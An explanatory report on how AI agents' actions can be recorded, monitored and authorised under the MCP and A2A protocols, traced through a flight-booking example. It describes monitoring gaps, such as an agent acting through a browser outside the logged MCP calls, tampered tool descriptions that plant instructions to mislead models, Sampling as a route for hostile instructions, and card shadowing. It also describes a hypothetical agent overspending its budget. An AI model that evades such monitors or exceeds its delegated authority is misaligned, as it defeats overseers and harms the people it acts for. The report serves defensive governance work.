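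Trace fields can connect more calls than handles because they work across different tools. The `traceparent` in the example has four parts: a format version, a long identifier for the whole trace, a shorter one for the step that caused this request, and a flag showing whether the sender recorded the step. A's host can create the long identifier when the employee makes the request and attach it to every call that follows.

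Several software kits already used these trace fields. The July revision standardized their names because a program that added its own prefix to `traceparent` would break the link between records, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal on trace fields. Kludex (2026) added tracing to the official Python kit in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*, but the kit still recorded nothing until a developer configured it to do so.

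Traces are not a complete audit record either. Nwodo and Garg point out that firms usually keep only a sample of their traces and soon delete them. They recommend a separate, lasting record of each request, with eight kinds of information:

- the chain of people and programs behind the call
- the server, method and tool
- the arguments
- any handles, and whether the caller was entitled to them
- the decision to allow or refuse the call, and the reason
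- the data that the call touched
- the result
- the trace identifier

For the flight search, the messages between A and D reliably include only the tool's name, the arguments and the result. A and D would have to add the rest from their own systems.

### What a gateway can read

The tool's name used to appear only in the request body, so a gateway had to read the whole body before applying a rule. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) gives this as the reason for the new headers. Körbächer describes a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute and block test machines from running any in a certain region. In most cases Körbächer has seen, nobody wrote such rules because reading the bodies was too expensive and unreliable.

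The headers make monitoring easier but don't give the gateway access to new information. Encrypted web connections protect both headers and bodies, so a gateway that can decrypt the headers can also decrypt the bodies.

A server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Without that rule, A's client could write `search_flights` in the header to get past the gateway and `buy_ticket` in the body. Servers on older versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't make this comparison. The MCP rules therefore recommend that gateways reject requests that use an older version, or state no version, instead of trusting their headers. Körbächer suggests sending older traffic to a second gateway that reads the bodies. Many firms will need a similar setup while old and new versions are both in use.

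D can also mark particular arguments for copying into headers, and A's client must then copy them. A gateway could use this to block purchases above €900, but only if D chooses to mark the price. D would also have to express the price in whole euros or as text, because the rules exclude decimal numbers. Accented names cause a smaller problem, because the client encodes a value such as "São Paulo" before putting it in a header, and a gateway rule that looks for the plain name will miss it.

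Some calls never reach a network gateway. MCP also lets an agent use a tool on the same computer through a direct text channel called stdio, which has no headers. If D supplied its flight search as a program for A to install, the gateway could see the program contacting D's website but not the MCP call.

Calls that a gateway blocks are also easy to lose, because D never receives them and so won't have them in its records. Nwodo and Garg recommend that the gateway keep its own record of each call it blocks, since these are often the most important events for security.

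The model's choice of tool also depends on the descriptions it received. Under the 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server could show different tools on different connections, or add new ones after a particular call. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) forbids both, although the list can still change over time and differ with the client's permissions. An overseer with the same permissions as A's agent can now fetch the list the agent would get, which should also help outsiders who scan servers.

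Clients may keep a copy of the tool list for a period the server sets. A gateway will then see fewer requests for the list and may not know which descriptions the model used on a given day. Saving the descriptions along with each call can deal with this problem. Körbächer adds that if someone tampers with a description that many clients share, perhaps by inserting instructions that mislead the model, the altered version can keep reaching them until the copy expires.

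### Approval by a person

Two programs can ask for a person's approval. A's host can show a prompt before it sends a call, and D's server can ask a question after it receives one. Suppose D charges €15 to hold a fare and wants the customer to agree. Under the new version, its server replies to the `hold_fare` call like this:

```
{"id": 2, "result": {"resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {"confirm": {"method": "elicitation/create",
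    "params": {"message": "Hold Munich, 9 April, for a 15 euro fee?"}}},
  "requestState": "eyJob2xk..."}}
```

A's host shows the question to the employee, who has a chance to notice the wrong month. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

Under the 2025 version, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides had to hold open. The answer came back as a separate request and could reach a different one of D's machines, which would have no record of the question. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the maintainers' talk, major providers had not offered the feature because of this problem. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the release announcement that the new method would let the company's tools ask users before creating a paid project or deleting data.

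The revision also forbids servers from questioning a user when no client request is in progress. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate explains that earlier versions only recommended this. Each question now relates to a call that A's agent made, so A can record the call, the question and the answer together. The gateway can also record all three, but the repeated call has a new `id`, so the gateway has to match it to the original call through the `requestState` text, if D supplied any, or by comparing the two calls' arguments.

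Neither the gateway nor D can confirm that a person saw the question. A's client sends back the word "accept", and a host that answered every question automatically would send the same message.

The revision weakens one other point of approval. MCP's Sampling feature lets a server request text from the client's model, and a proper implementation gets a person's approval first. The maintainers have deprecated Sampling and advise servers to contact a model provider directly. If servers do that, A would not see that use of a model. Few clients ever supported Sampling, and according to the MCP proposal to deprecate it, removing it improves security because the feature gave servers a way to send hostile instructions to the client's model.

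### Log messages and OpenTelemetry

MCP's Logging feature let D's server send messages about its work to A's client. For example, D might have reported that its fare data was six hours old. Each message had one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency". The July revision deprecated the feature, and Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) states that it will remain in the specification for at least twelve months. While it remains, a server may send log messages only in response to a request that asks for them.

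The maintainers' reasons were that other logging systems are more mature and that every MCP client and server had to deal with the extra complexity. They recommend OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. A local server can instead write to its error output, which the host can read.

OpenTelemetry may well give D better records, but D decides where they go. Logging sent records over the connection that A and D already shared. With OpenTelemetry, A sees D's records only if the two firms arrange it, and A may need many such arrangements because its agent may use dozens of servers. *Deprecated features*, in the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its official Python kit, confirms that nothing within the protocol replaces Logging.

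The old feature was never a reliable audit channel, though, because servers did not have to use it. Its rules also banned personally identifying information from the messages, so an investigator could not have learned from them which employee made a request.

OpenTelemetry's support for AI agents is unfinished. The trace fields use stable formats, but the names of the details inside each record are not yet stable. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which covers operations such as creating an agent, still had the status "Development" in April 2026, as did its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to a model. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, tells its readers to expect further changes.

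The conventions have also had to keep up with changes to MCP. OpenTelemetry's list of MCP fields, which has since moved to a separate project, included one for the session identifier, which the new version of MCP no longer has. Until the conventions are finished, A may need a different query for each supplier to find all failed flight bookings, and an update could break any of those queries. An overseer who wants comparable records across many firms has a stronger reason than A to want the field names settled soon.

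### What the specification requires

The MCP specification sets out requirements ("must"), recommendations ("should") and options ("may") for programs. A developer who has a reason to ignore a recommendation can still comply with the protocol.

| Matter | Required | Recommended | Left to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User consent to tool use | None in the rules for tools | A person can refuse any tool call | How the person sees and refuses calls |
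| Approval before a risky call | None | The client asks for confirmation and shows the arguments | Which calls count as risky |
| Logging | None | The client logs tool use for audit | What to record, and for how long |
| Trace fields | The standard format, if a program sends them | None | Whether to send them |
| Client's identity | None | A self-chosen name, and a permission check for remote servers | Other ways to establish identity |
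| Method and tool name | In the headers of each remote tool call | None | Whether any gateway uses them |

The rules for tools are weaker than the 2025 specification's general principle of explicit consent. A program that asks for consent before each purchase and one that never asks can both comply with these rules.

Most of the firm requirements concern things the program at the other end can check. D's server can detect a missing header and refuse the request, but it cannot detect whether A showed anyone a prompt or kept a log. A client that omits the headers will stop working with servers that follow the new version, so network effects will help keep the headers in place, but they put no such pressure on A to keep its approval prompts.

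The maintainers could have made the trace fields mandatory. D's server could easily reject calls without a trace field, just as it rejects calls without a tool name. The maintainers chose instead to document what some developers were already doing, without asking the rest to change.

Cancellation is also only partly mandatory. If A's client closes the connection on which it is waiting for a reply, D's server must treat the request as cancelled, but the rules only recommend that it stop work as soon as practical. That makes little difference to a flight search, but after cancelling a payment, A would still have to find out whether the money had been sent.

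Longer jobs can use Tasks, an optional extension that gives the client a handle for checking, updating or cancelling the job. An experimental version also let a client list its jobs. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of that operation. The maintainers thought listing was unsafe without sessions because a server no longer had a reliable way to determine which tasks to show to which client. If A's agent loses the handle to a task, A now has no standard way to find the task and stop it.

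### What no record of the call can show

Even a perfect record of the flight search would not show why the agent chose April, because MCP has no standard field for an agent's reasons. A can save the text the model wrote before the call, but that text may not mention the date, or may give a reason that played no part in the choice. A can at least see from the employee's original message that the date was wrong.

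The record also covers only what passed through MCP. If the agent can use a web browser or run commands on a computer, it can search for flights without making a tool call to D. A network gateway might detect a visit to an airline's website, but the request would have no `Mcp-Name` header. The agent could therefore have bought a ticket even if the record shows no call to `buy_ticket`.

A monitor can see just as little of D's side of the exchange. It can see that D's server returned a list of flights, but not whether D left out cheaper ones, passed A's travel plans to an advertiser or called another company's tool. The name `search_flights` is only a label that D chose. Under MCP, clients should not trust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server.

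Finally, the firm that keeps a record may alter it. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, argues that traces and logs are only as trustworthy as whoever keeps them, and promotes an open-source gateway called cMCP as a partial answer. The gateway runs in a protected part of a computer's processor, which the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. It checks each call against a written policy and produces a signed record, so an outsider can verify which policy the gateway applied and which tools the agent called, without relying on A's word.

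Siddique acknowledges the limits of this approach. Researchers have extracted the signing keys from such processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. cMCP is also still a developer preview, and its records stop at the gateway. They could prove that A's agent called D's flight-search tool and that the policy allowed the call, but not what D's server did with the request.

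## What public tool registries show to outsiders

People outside a firm, such as academics or a financial regulator, can't read the firm's logs of its own agents, but they can often read descriptions of the tools that agents use. Under MCP, every server describes its tools in the same format, and many developers publish these descriptions to attract users. One program can therefore read the tool descriptions of thousands of unrelated suppliers.

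Outsiders can use public registries to find tool servers. In September 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) opened the MCP Registry, an official list of public servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A supplier such as firm D submits a record with its server's name, a short description, and the web address or software package that clients need. D must also prove that it controls the web domain or account named in the record (Model Context Protocol, *The MCP Registry*).

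### Counting 177,000 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses public data instead of company logs to study what agents can do. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the project is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and added entries from Smithery, a commercial registry, which produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and projects that no user had starred, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the documentation and discard anything that was not a real server. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, all published between November 2024 and February 2026.

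Such totals depend heavily on what counts as a serious project. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) kept 33,319 GitHub projects that had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Requiring all three criteria would have left only 3,703.

The language model also sorted Stein's tools by their direct effect. The download shares below cover the whole period.

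| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: analyses data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changes something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Fourteen human reviewers, who did not see the model's answers, agreed with it 81 percent of the time.

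Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, action tools' share rose even more, from 21 to 71 percent.

Download counts measure how often tools are installed, not how often agents call them. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures from npm and PyPI, the standard sources of JavaScript and Python packages. Those figures leave out remote servers, which need no installation, and tools built into chat programs. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what firms run every day.

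Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 20 tools that click or type and five that only read, an agent that installs it just to read web pages adds 20 uses to the action total and five to the perception total. A few popular servers of this kind could shift the trend, because 13 servers account for 79 percent of npm downloads. The early figures come from a much smaller market, with about 80,000 downloads in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026. The trend is good evidence that developers increasingly give agents tools that can act, but weak evidence of how often agents use those tools.

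Tool lists can still give a regulator early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chat program and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein also counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That 34-fold rise roughly matches the 36-fold rise in public tools of all kinds. The list is more useful for showing what kinds of payments AI agents can make, and therefore which firms a regulator should interview.

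Studying public tool registries will reveal less if agents keep moving to general-purpose tools. A tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent could use a browser tool to buy a flight, edit an encyclopedia or download malware. Tools that agents write for themselves as needed may never appear in a public registry.

### Why an audit can expire without notice

Stein read each server's documentation only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, and so could not track how its tools changed. The official registry could not have supplied this history, because its format has no field for tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the entire registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in its 72,606 version records, which covered 21,643 servers.

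According to Model Context Protocol, a supplier can't edit a published record and must submit a new version instead. But the record for a remote server mainly gives the server's address, so the supplier can change the tools there at any time without updating the record.

An auditor might test D's `hold_fare` tool and confirm that it only reserves a seat. A week later, D could change the tool so that it buys the ticket unless the customer cancels within a day, while keeping the same name, registry record and web address. The audit would then be wrong, and nothing in the registry would alert the auditor or the firms relying on the audit. Even if D also updated the tool's description, A's host could detect the change only if it had kept the old text.

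Kraishan compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. Just over half had changed their description, package or address. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was what Kraishan calls "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

Most of these changes may be harmless. The description changed for 36.4 percent of the servers, but that could be as minor as a corrected typo. The 4.2 percent, or 370 servers, that kept their registry name but moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

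Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done on the day of publication can be out of date by that evening. Some of these changes were probably just developers fixing listings they had just published, so the figure doesn't show that established tools change daily.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's security scanner, though only 56 percent of the warnings Kraishan checked by hand were correct. The changes may not cause the weaknesses, as both may come from careless maintenance. If so, frequent silent changes would be an easy-to-check warning sign for people who can't inspect the code.

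Kraishan recommends that the registry store tool definitions with every version, publish machine-readable differences between versions, and require users to consent again when a server moves to a new host. In the meantime, a client can save the host name and the package's digital fingerprint when it first connects, and warn the user if either changes.

Storing tool definitions is technically easy. AWS's *McpToolsDescriptor* documents an optional field for them in Amazon's agent registry. The designers of the Server Card, a small public file that describes an MCP server before anyone connects to it, chose to leave tools out. *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) explains that clients are supposed to fetch the current list from the server itself. The card became a final MCP extension in October 2026, according to Lumar's *MCP server card*.

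### Locked servers

An outsider who can't get tool definitions from a registry can try requesting them from each server. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried this with 179 remote servers from Smithery and the official registry. Only 76 were reachable, and 63 of those required credentials to list any tools. Six more failed to connect properly, which left seven to scan. The scanner found no malicious instructions in those seven, but this is little evidence about the rest.

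Sohail describes this as a trade-off between security and observability. D's login protects its customers from attackers, but it also prevents researchers from checking D's tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model.

The sample was small, and one company, Smithery, hosted 56 of the 76 reachable servers. Smithery puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of the 56 required credentials, compared with ten of the 20 hosted elsewhere. The age of the data is also uncertain, because Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025 but the official registry opened that September. If June is right, the data are now about 18 months old.

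A larger study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a less extreme split. It used search engines for internet-connected systems to find 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55 percent offered their tools to anyone and the rest required some kind of credential.

The open servers are not a representative sample of the rest. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined looked like tests or demonstrations, although one let any visitor search more than 5,000 customer records that its owner had meant to keep internal. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, did not test servers that required credentials. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one July 2026 scan, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. Outside scans are therefore likely to include too many short-lived experiments and too few of the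 servers that handle real bookings and payments, which have the most reason to restrict access.

This conflict comes partly from a design choice. A server could show its tool list to everyone and require credentials only to call a tool, but Smithery requires a login for both. Some suppliers may also want to keep their lists private, because a list can reveal an unannounced product or a service built for one customer.

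### A public log of tool definitions

Sohail proposes a public log modelled on Certificate Transparency, which addresses a similar problem on the web. A website proves its identity with a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust. If that organisation makes a mistake or hackers break in, an impostor may get a valid certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request. Padilla found MCP servers by searching the same logs for addresses containing "mcp".

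These logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The log combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left, which the operator signs. Any change to an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator needs to supply only one hash from each level, or about 20 for a log of a million entries.

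For D's flight search, such a log could work as follows:

1. D submits its tool definitions when it launches the server and whenever it changes them.
2. The log adds the definitions and returns signed proof that it has done so.
3. When A's agent logs in, D's server sends a hash of its current definitions, and A's gateway checks it against the log. The gateway should also compute the hash of the list it receives, in case D sends an old one.
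4. Anyone can read the log without credentials, scan the definitions for hidden instructions and see when the description of `hold_fare` changed.

The log would show that a definition had changed, but not whether the tool does what its definition says. D could rewrite the software behind `hold_fare` without changing the description. A server that shows different tools to different customers would need a log entry for each list. If D logged only the hashes to protect its secrets, outsiders would learn when something changed but not what. Sohail also proposes the simpler step of adding fields to registry records for a hash of the definitions, the date of the last security scan and a link to its results. Neither idea has been tested, and Sohail presents both as directions for further work.

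Storage would cost very little. If every version record in Kraishan's snapshot included definitions of the maximum length Amazon's registry allows, about 100,000 characters, the definitions would take up 7.4 gigabytes. There would be more entries than version records, because remote servers can change their tools without publishing a new version, but even a hundred times as much data would fit on one ordinary disk.

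Getting suppliers to submit definitions and clients to check them is the larger task. It will probably never be easier for the registry than it is now, because the registry is still in preview and its maintainers warn users to expect breaking changes. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* gave no date for a stable first version. Adding a required field now would inconvenience few people, but after a stable release, every marketplace and client that reads the records might have to adapt.

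The check at login would be harder to introduce, because it requires changing MCP and the clients already in use. If clients refused all unlogged servers immediately, they would have none to connect to. A workable requirement would start with new and updated servers, and clients would give warnings for a while before refusing connections. Each year of delay adds servers and clients that would have to change.

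Delaying a log also means that some records are permanently lost. A log that opens in 2028 can't include a remote tool's 2026 description unless someone saved a copy. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from public source code, but that method doesn't work for remote servers whose code is private.

### Who gets to look

Without a public log, the companies that host servers or carry their traffic can see much more than outsiders can. Smithery controls the login to the servers it hosts, so it is well placed to inspect tools that Sohail could not. Cloudflare's network served 65 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached. A company that runs gateways for many customers could compare their calls, if its contracts allow it. These firms could spot a dangerous change across hundreds of servers, but they have no general duty to tell anyone.

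The official registry's maintainers leave security scanning to package sites and to the marketplaces that copy its records. Those marketplaces can add download counts, user ratings and scan results, as Model Context Protocol describes, and they can choose which servers to list. Anthropic runs one, according to its *MCP Subregistry Server*. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes search services that would let agents find tools themselves, using information such as the publisher's identity and patterns of use. The operator of a popular search service would see what agents were looking for before they called any tool.

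Governments can combine public data with evidence that researchers usually can't get. In Stein's comparison of monitoring methods, public tool lists provide early, cheap data but little information about who uses a tool. Survey results from regulated companies arrive months or years later but can cover private, high-stakes uses. Records from the companies that provide models and agents show actual use, but a government needs an agreement or a legal power to obtain them.

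Such powers matter most for private tools. The official registry does not accept servers that only a narrow group can reach, and its maintainers advise firms to list those in their own registries. A bank's internal payment tools and a hospital's tools for patient records would probably be in those private registries. Stein's counts are therefore a lower bound and may miss many of the tools that could do the most harm.

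The common format could still help regulators inspect private tools. A private registry can use the same interface as the public one, so a regulator entitled to inspect a bank's registry could use programs written for public data. But if the bank copied the official format exactly, the regulator would find no tool definitions there either.

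## What is lost when one agent delegates to another

A tool list, public or private, covers only the tools an agent can call directly. When firm A's purchasing agent delegates all the arrangements for a trip to firm B's travel agent, the relevant tools are B's, and A may never learn which ones B's agent used.

### From the Agent Card to the itinerary

B publishes its Agent Card at a fixed address on its website. In shortened form, the card might look like this:

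```
{"name": "Business Travel Agent",
 "version": "4.2.0",
 "provider": {"organization": "Firm B", "url": "..."},
 "supportedInterfaces": [{"url": "...", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "skills": [{"name": "Book a trip",
             "description": "Books flights and hotels within a budget"}],
 "signatures": ["..."]}
```

The A2A Protocol specification requires an agent's card to give the agent's name, a description and a version number. The card doesn't have to name the firm that runs the agent, and it has no field for the underlying model. An investigator who had saved this card would know that version 4.2.0 took the booking, but would have to ask B which model that version used. The skill descriptions are written in ordinary prose for a client's model to read, so "within a budget" doesn't commit B to anything precise.

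Signing the card is optional too. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that the work goes to an impostor. B can guard against this by putting the card into a standard layout and signing it with a private key. A's client then checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the card has been changed. A valid signature proves only that the holder of the key signed this exact card, so A still has to find out whether the key belongs to B and whether B should get the job.

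A's agent then sends its request: a two-day trip to the Munich trade fair from 9 March 2027, for under €900 in total. B's server normally creates a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state. The task can pause if B's agent needs more information or an authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open, or have B send updates to an address A chooses. Several people at A can follow the same task live, and B must send them all the same updates in the same order.

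When B's agent finishes, A receives something like this:

```
{"task": {"id": "task-7041",
          "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
                     "timestamp": "2027-01-14T10:22:31Z"},
          "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "itinerary-1",
            "parts": [{"text": "Munich, 9 to 10 April 2027. Confirmed."}]}]}}
```

The state was "working" while B's agent misread the date, chose a hotel and called C's payment tool, and it would have been the same if the agent had done everything correctly.

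A should keep its own copy of the exchange, because B decides which messages stay in the task's history. For a quick job, B's agent may reply with a single message and create no task, so A has no task identifier it can use to look up the job or cancel it.

Version 1.0 of A2A added an operation for listing tasks, a control that MCP's Tasks extension no longer offers. Once the employee notices the wrong month, A can find all its unfinished bookings at B and ask B to cancel any with the same error. B's server will try to cancel them, but the specification does not guarantee success. A completed task cannot be cancelled, so A would have to seek a refund for the Munich trip some other way.

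### Why B may keep its work private

A2A's principle of opaque execution lets agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". B has good reasons to want this. B may be better than rival travel agents because of the instructions it gives the model, and a full list of its tools could help an attacker. Its agent's memory may also contain details of other customers' trips, which A has no right to see.

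Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, agree that this opacity lets firms cooperate while each builds its agent in its own way. But they add that it makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder, and they expect serious commercial use to need better audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

The principle covers very different kinds of information. How B's agent reasoned about the trip is internal to B, but C and A's bank already know about the €2,900 payment. B could send A a receipt that lists each payment, each booking and each other agent it hired, without revealing any instructions or memory.

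B may have a commercial reason to withhold even such a receipt. If B buys a hotel room for €200 and sells it for €260, the receipt might reveal B's margin. B could instead send A only a hash of the receipt and show the full text to an investigator or arbitrator if a dispute arose. The hash would expose any later change to the receipt, but not anything B left out from the start.

The core of A2A defines no such receipt. Firms that have built services around opacity would probably strongly resist a revision that abolished it, but receipts would leave it intact. Records could therefore improve greatly even if the principle of opacity is locked in.

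### Where A's trace ends

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends carrying a trace identifier in a web header called `traceparent`, whose format MCP's trace fields also use. If B's software copies A's identifier into its call to C's payment tool, an investigator who has A's and C's records can match the charge to the employee's request even if B refuses to help. Otherwise, A's trace ends when the request reaches B.

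A has little power to insist that B support tracing. A2A has an optional Traceability extension, which adds identifiers for following a request from agent to agent. B can declare an extension mandatory and must then reject clients that don't support it, but A can't require an extension of B. If A asks for one that B lacks, B should ignore that and continue with the task. A's best protection is to read B's agent card beforehand and choose another agent if the extension is missing.

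Even an unbroken trace gives A only matching identifiers. To reconstruct the booking, A would need more from B:

| What A wants to know | What A already has | What B would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Did B's agent change the dates or budget? | Its own request and the itinerary | The agent's tool calls, with their arguments |
| Did another agent do part of the work? | Nothing | The other agent's identity and task identifier |
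| Did anyone approve the charge? | Any question that B sent to A | B's record of approvals on its side |
| Which payment belongs to this task? | The charge on its account | C's payment reference, stored with the task |
| What software made the error? | The agent's version, if A saved the card | The model and settings in use at the time |

B may have to assemble some of this from separate systems. A2A carries information about the user or client in the web request, not in its messages, so if B stores only the tasks, it will have a record of what someone asked for but not who asked. Ghumare reports that developers complain of a related problem, that a request can pass through A2A, a gateway and several MCP servers, each with its own monitoring.

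### How five protocols scored on governance

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, scored five protocols on how well they support the governance of groups of agents. Besides MCP and A2A, they assessed IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a routing protocol called the Agent Network Protocol, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They checked each specification for six features: membership rules, structured debate, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. Full support for a feature earned two points, and partial support earned one. No protocol scored more than 2 out of 12, and MCP and A2A scored 1 each.

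Those totals have little bearing on the Munich trip, which needs no debate or vote. Kang and Diponegoro had in mind decisions that agents make together, such as whether a computer system meets a company's compliance rules. But escalation and audit matter for almost any delegated task.

Kang and Diponegoro give a protocol full marks on escalation only if it defines when a decision goes to a human authority and how it gets there. In their example, a decision goes to a vice president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. They found escalation absent from all five protocols. MCP lets a server ask a user questions, but they did not count this as escalation because no level of risk or doubt triggers it.

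Kang and Diponegoro probably should have given A2A partial credit. If B's agent needs a person's approval, it can pause the task in a state called "authorisation required" and explain why. A's agent can then pause its own task and pass the question up to the employee, as Ghumare explains. B's agent could have asked about the €2,900 in this way. This meets the half of Kang and Diponegoro's definition that calls for a mechanism, but their assessment of A2A does not discuss it. They are right that A2A lacks the other half, the conditions, since it does not require B's agent to ask, whatever the price.

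A single trigger for everyone would work badly. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. A threshold of €1,000 might suit a travel budget but would send a bank's staff too many requests. A protocol could instead standardise how customers state their thresholds and let each customer choose the amount.

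To assess auditability, Kang and Diponegoro looked for tamper-evident logs that would let someone reconstruct a decision. One common method includes a hash of the previous entry in each new one, which makes later edits detectable. If B held the only copy, it could still edit an entry and recalculate the hashes in every entry after it, so A or someone else needs to keep a recent hash.

Kang and Diponegoro's sample log entry has a further weakness in disputes between firms. It uses an HMAC, a check code made with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can forge a code as well as verify one. A public-key signature would be better evidence because only B could have made it, and A could still check it.

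Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP and ERC-8004 partial marks for audit and gave the other three none. The mark for MCP is out of date, because they assessed the November 2025 version and based the mark partly on sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed. The revision standardised trace fields but added no tamper-evident log, so a new assessment would be unlikely to give full marks. The scoring also looks uneven, because MCP received credit for sessions and structured replies but A2A received none for tasks that have identifiers, timestamps and a history. Ghumare reports that ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, so ACP was no longer a separate competitor when Kang and Diponegoro scored it.

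A more basic limitation is that Kang and Diponegoro deliberately scored only what each specification contains, and they acknowledge that firms can build good governance on top. B could comply with A2A whether it kept excellent records or none. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what B does, though a reasonable one to what A can expect from a supplier it knows nothing about.

### Whose authority an agent carries

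When C's payment tool receives a request from a program at B, C needs to know which agent sent it, on whose behalf, and what that person allowed. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call for shared systems to provide this kind of information. Their proposals include identifiers for agents, ways to tie an agent to a responsible person or company, and ways to reverse an agent's actions.

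A signed agent identifier works much like a signed card. B's agent signs its request with a private key, and C checks the signature against B's known public key. This is safer than an ordinary access token, which works for anyone who gets a copy. According to NIST, people commonly give agents their own passwords instead, which makes it hard to establish later whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

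The identifier shows that B's agent made the request, but C also needs proof that A authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. One credential would identify the user, another the agent, and a third would record what the user allowed that agent to do.

For the Munich trip, A could sign a permission for B's agent to spend up to €900 on travel for 9 and 10 March. B would pass C a narrower permission for a single payment, along with proof that it came from A's permission. C's tool would check the signatures and reject a €2,900 charge. NIST points to an emerging specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry such limits along a chain of agents so that authority narrows as they delegate it.

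A price limit would not have caught the wrong month if the April trip had cost €850. Catching that error would require the permission to include the dates and someone to compare them with the booking. C may know only the amount, so the airline or hotel might have to make this check.

Delegated authority also has to end. Suppose A discovers the error at 10:00 and withdraws its permission. If C checks with the issuer before each payment, the withdrawal takes effect at once, but the issuer learns about every purchase and its outages can stop payments. If C instead accepts any signed permission that has not expired, a one-day permission might work until the next morning. A five-minute permission would expire sooner, but an A2A task can run for days, so B's agent would have to renew it many times. Each renewal would give A another chance to stop the work, but stopping it would not recover money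 already spent.

NIST is planning a project on these problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to revoke agents' keys, tie their actions to human approval and keep tamper-proof logs of what the agents did and intended. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

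The first stage will cover agents inside organisations, where they are easier to control and observe. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, and their list of relevant standards includes MCP but not A2A. This is a practical place to start, but it postpones the hardest part of the booking, when C must decide whether to trust an agent from a firm it may never have dealt with.

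### Signed purchase mandates

Companies that handle payments want some of this evidence for their own use. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records called mandates. Shoppers can sign a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price if they are present, or an intent mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price, if they want an agent to buy something later. A separate payment mandate lets banks and card networks see that an agent was involved.

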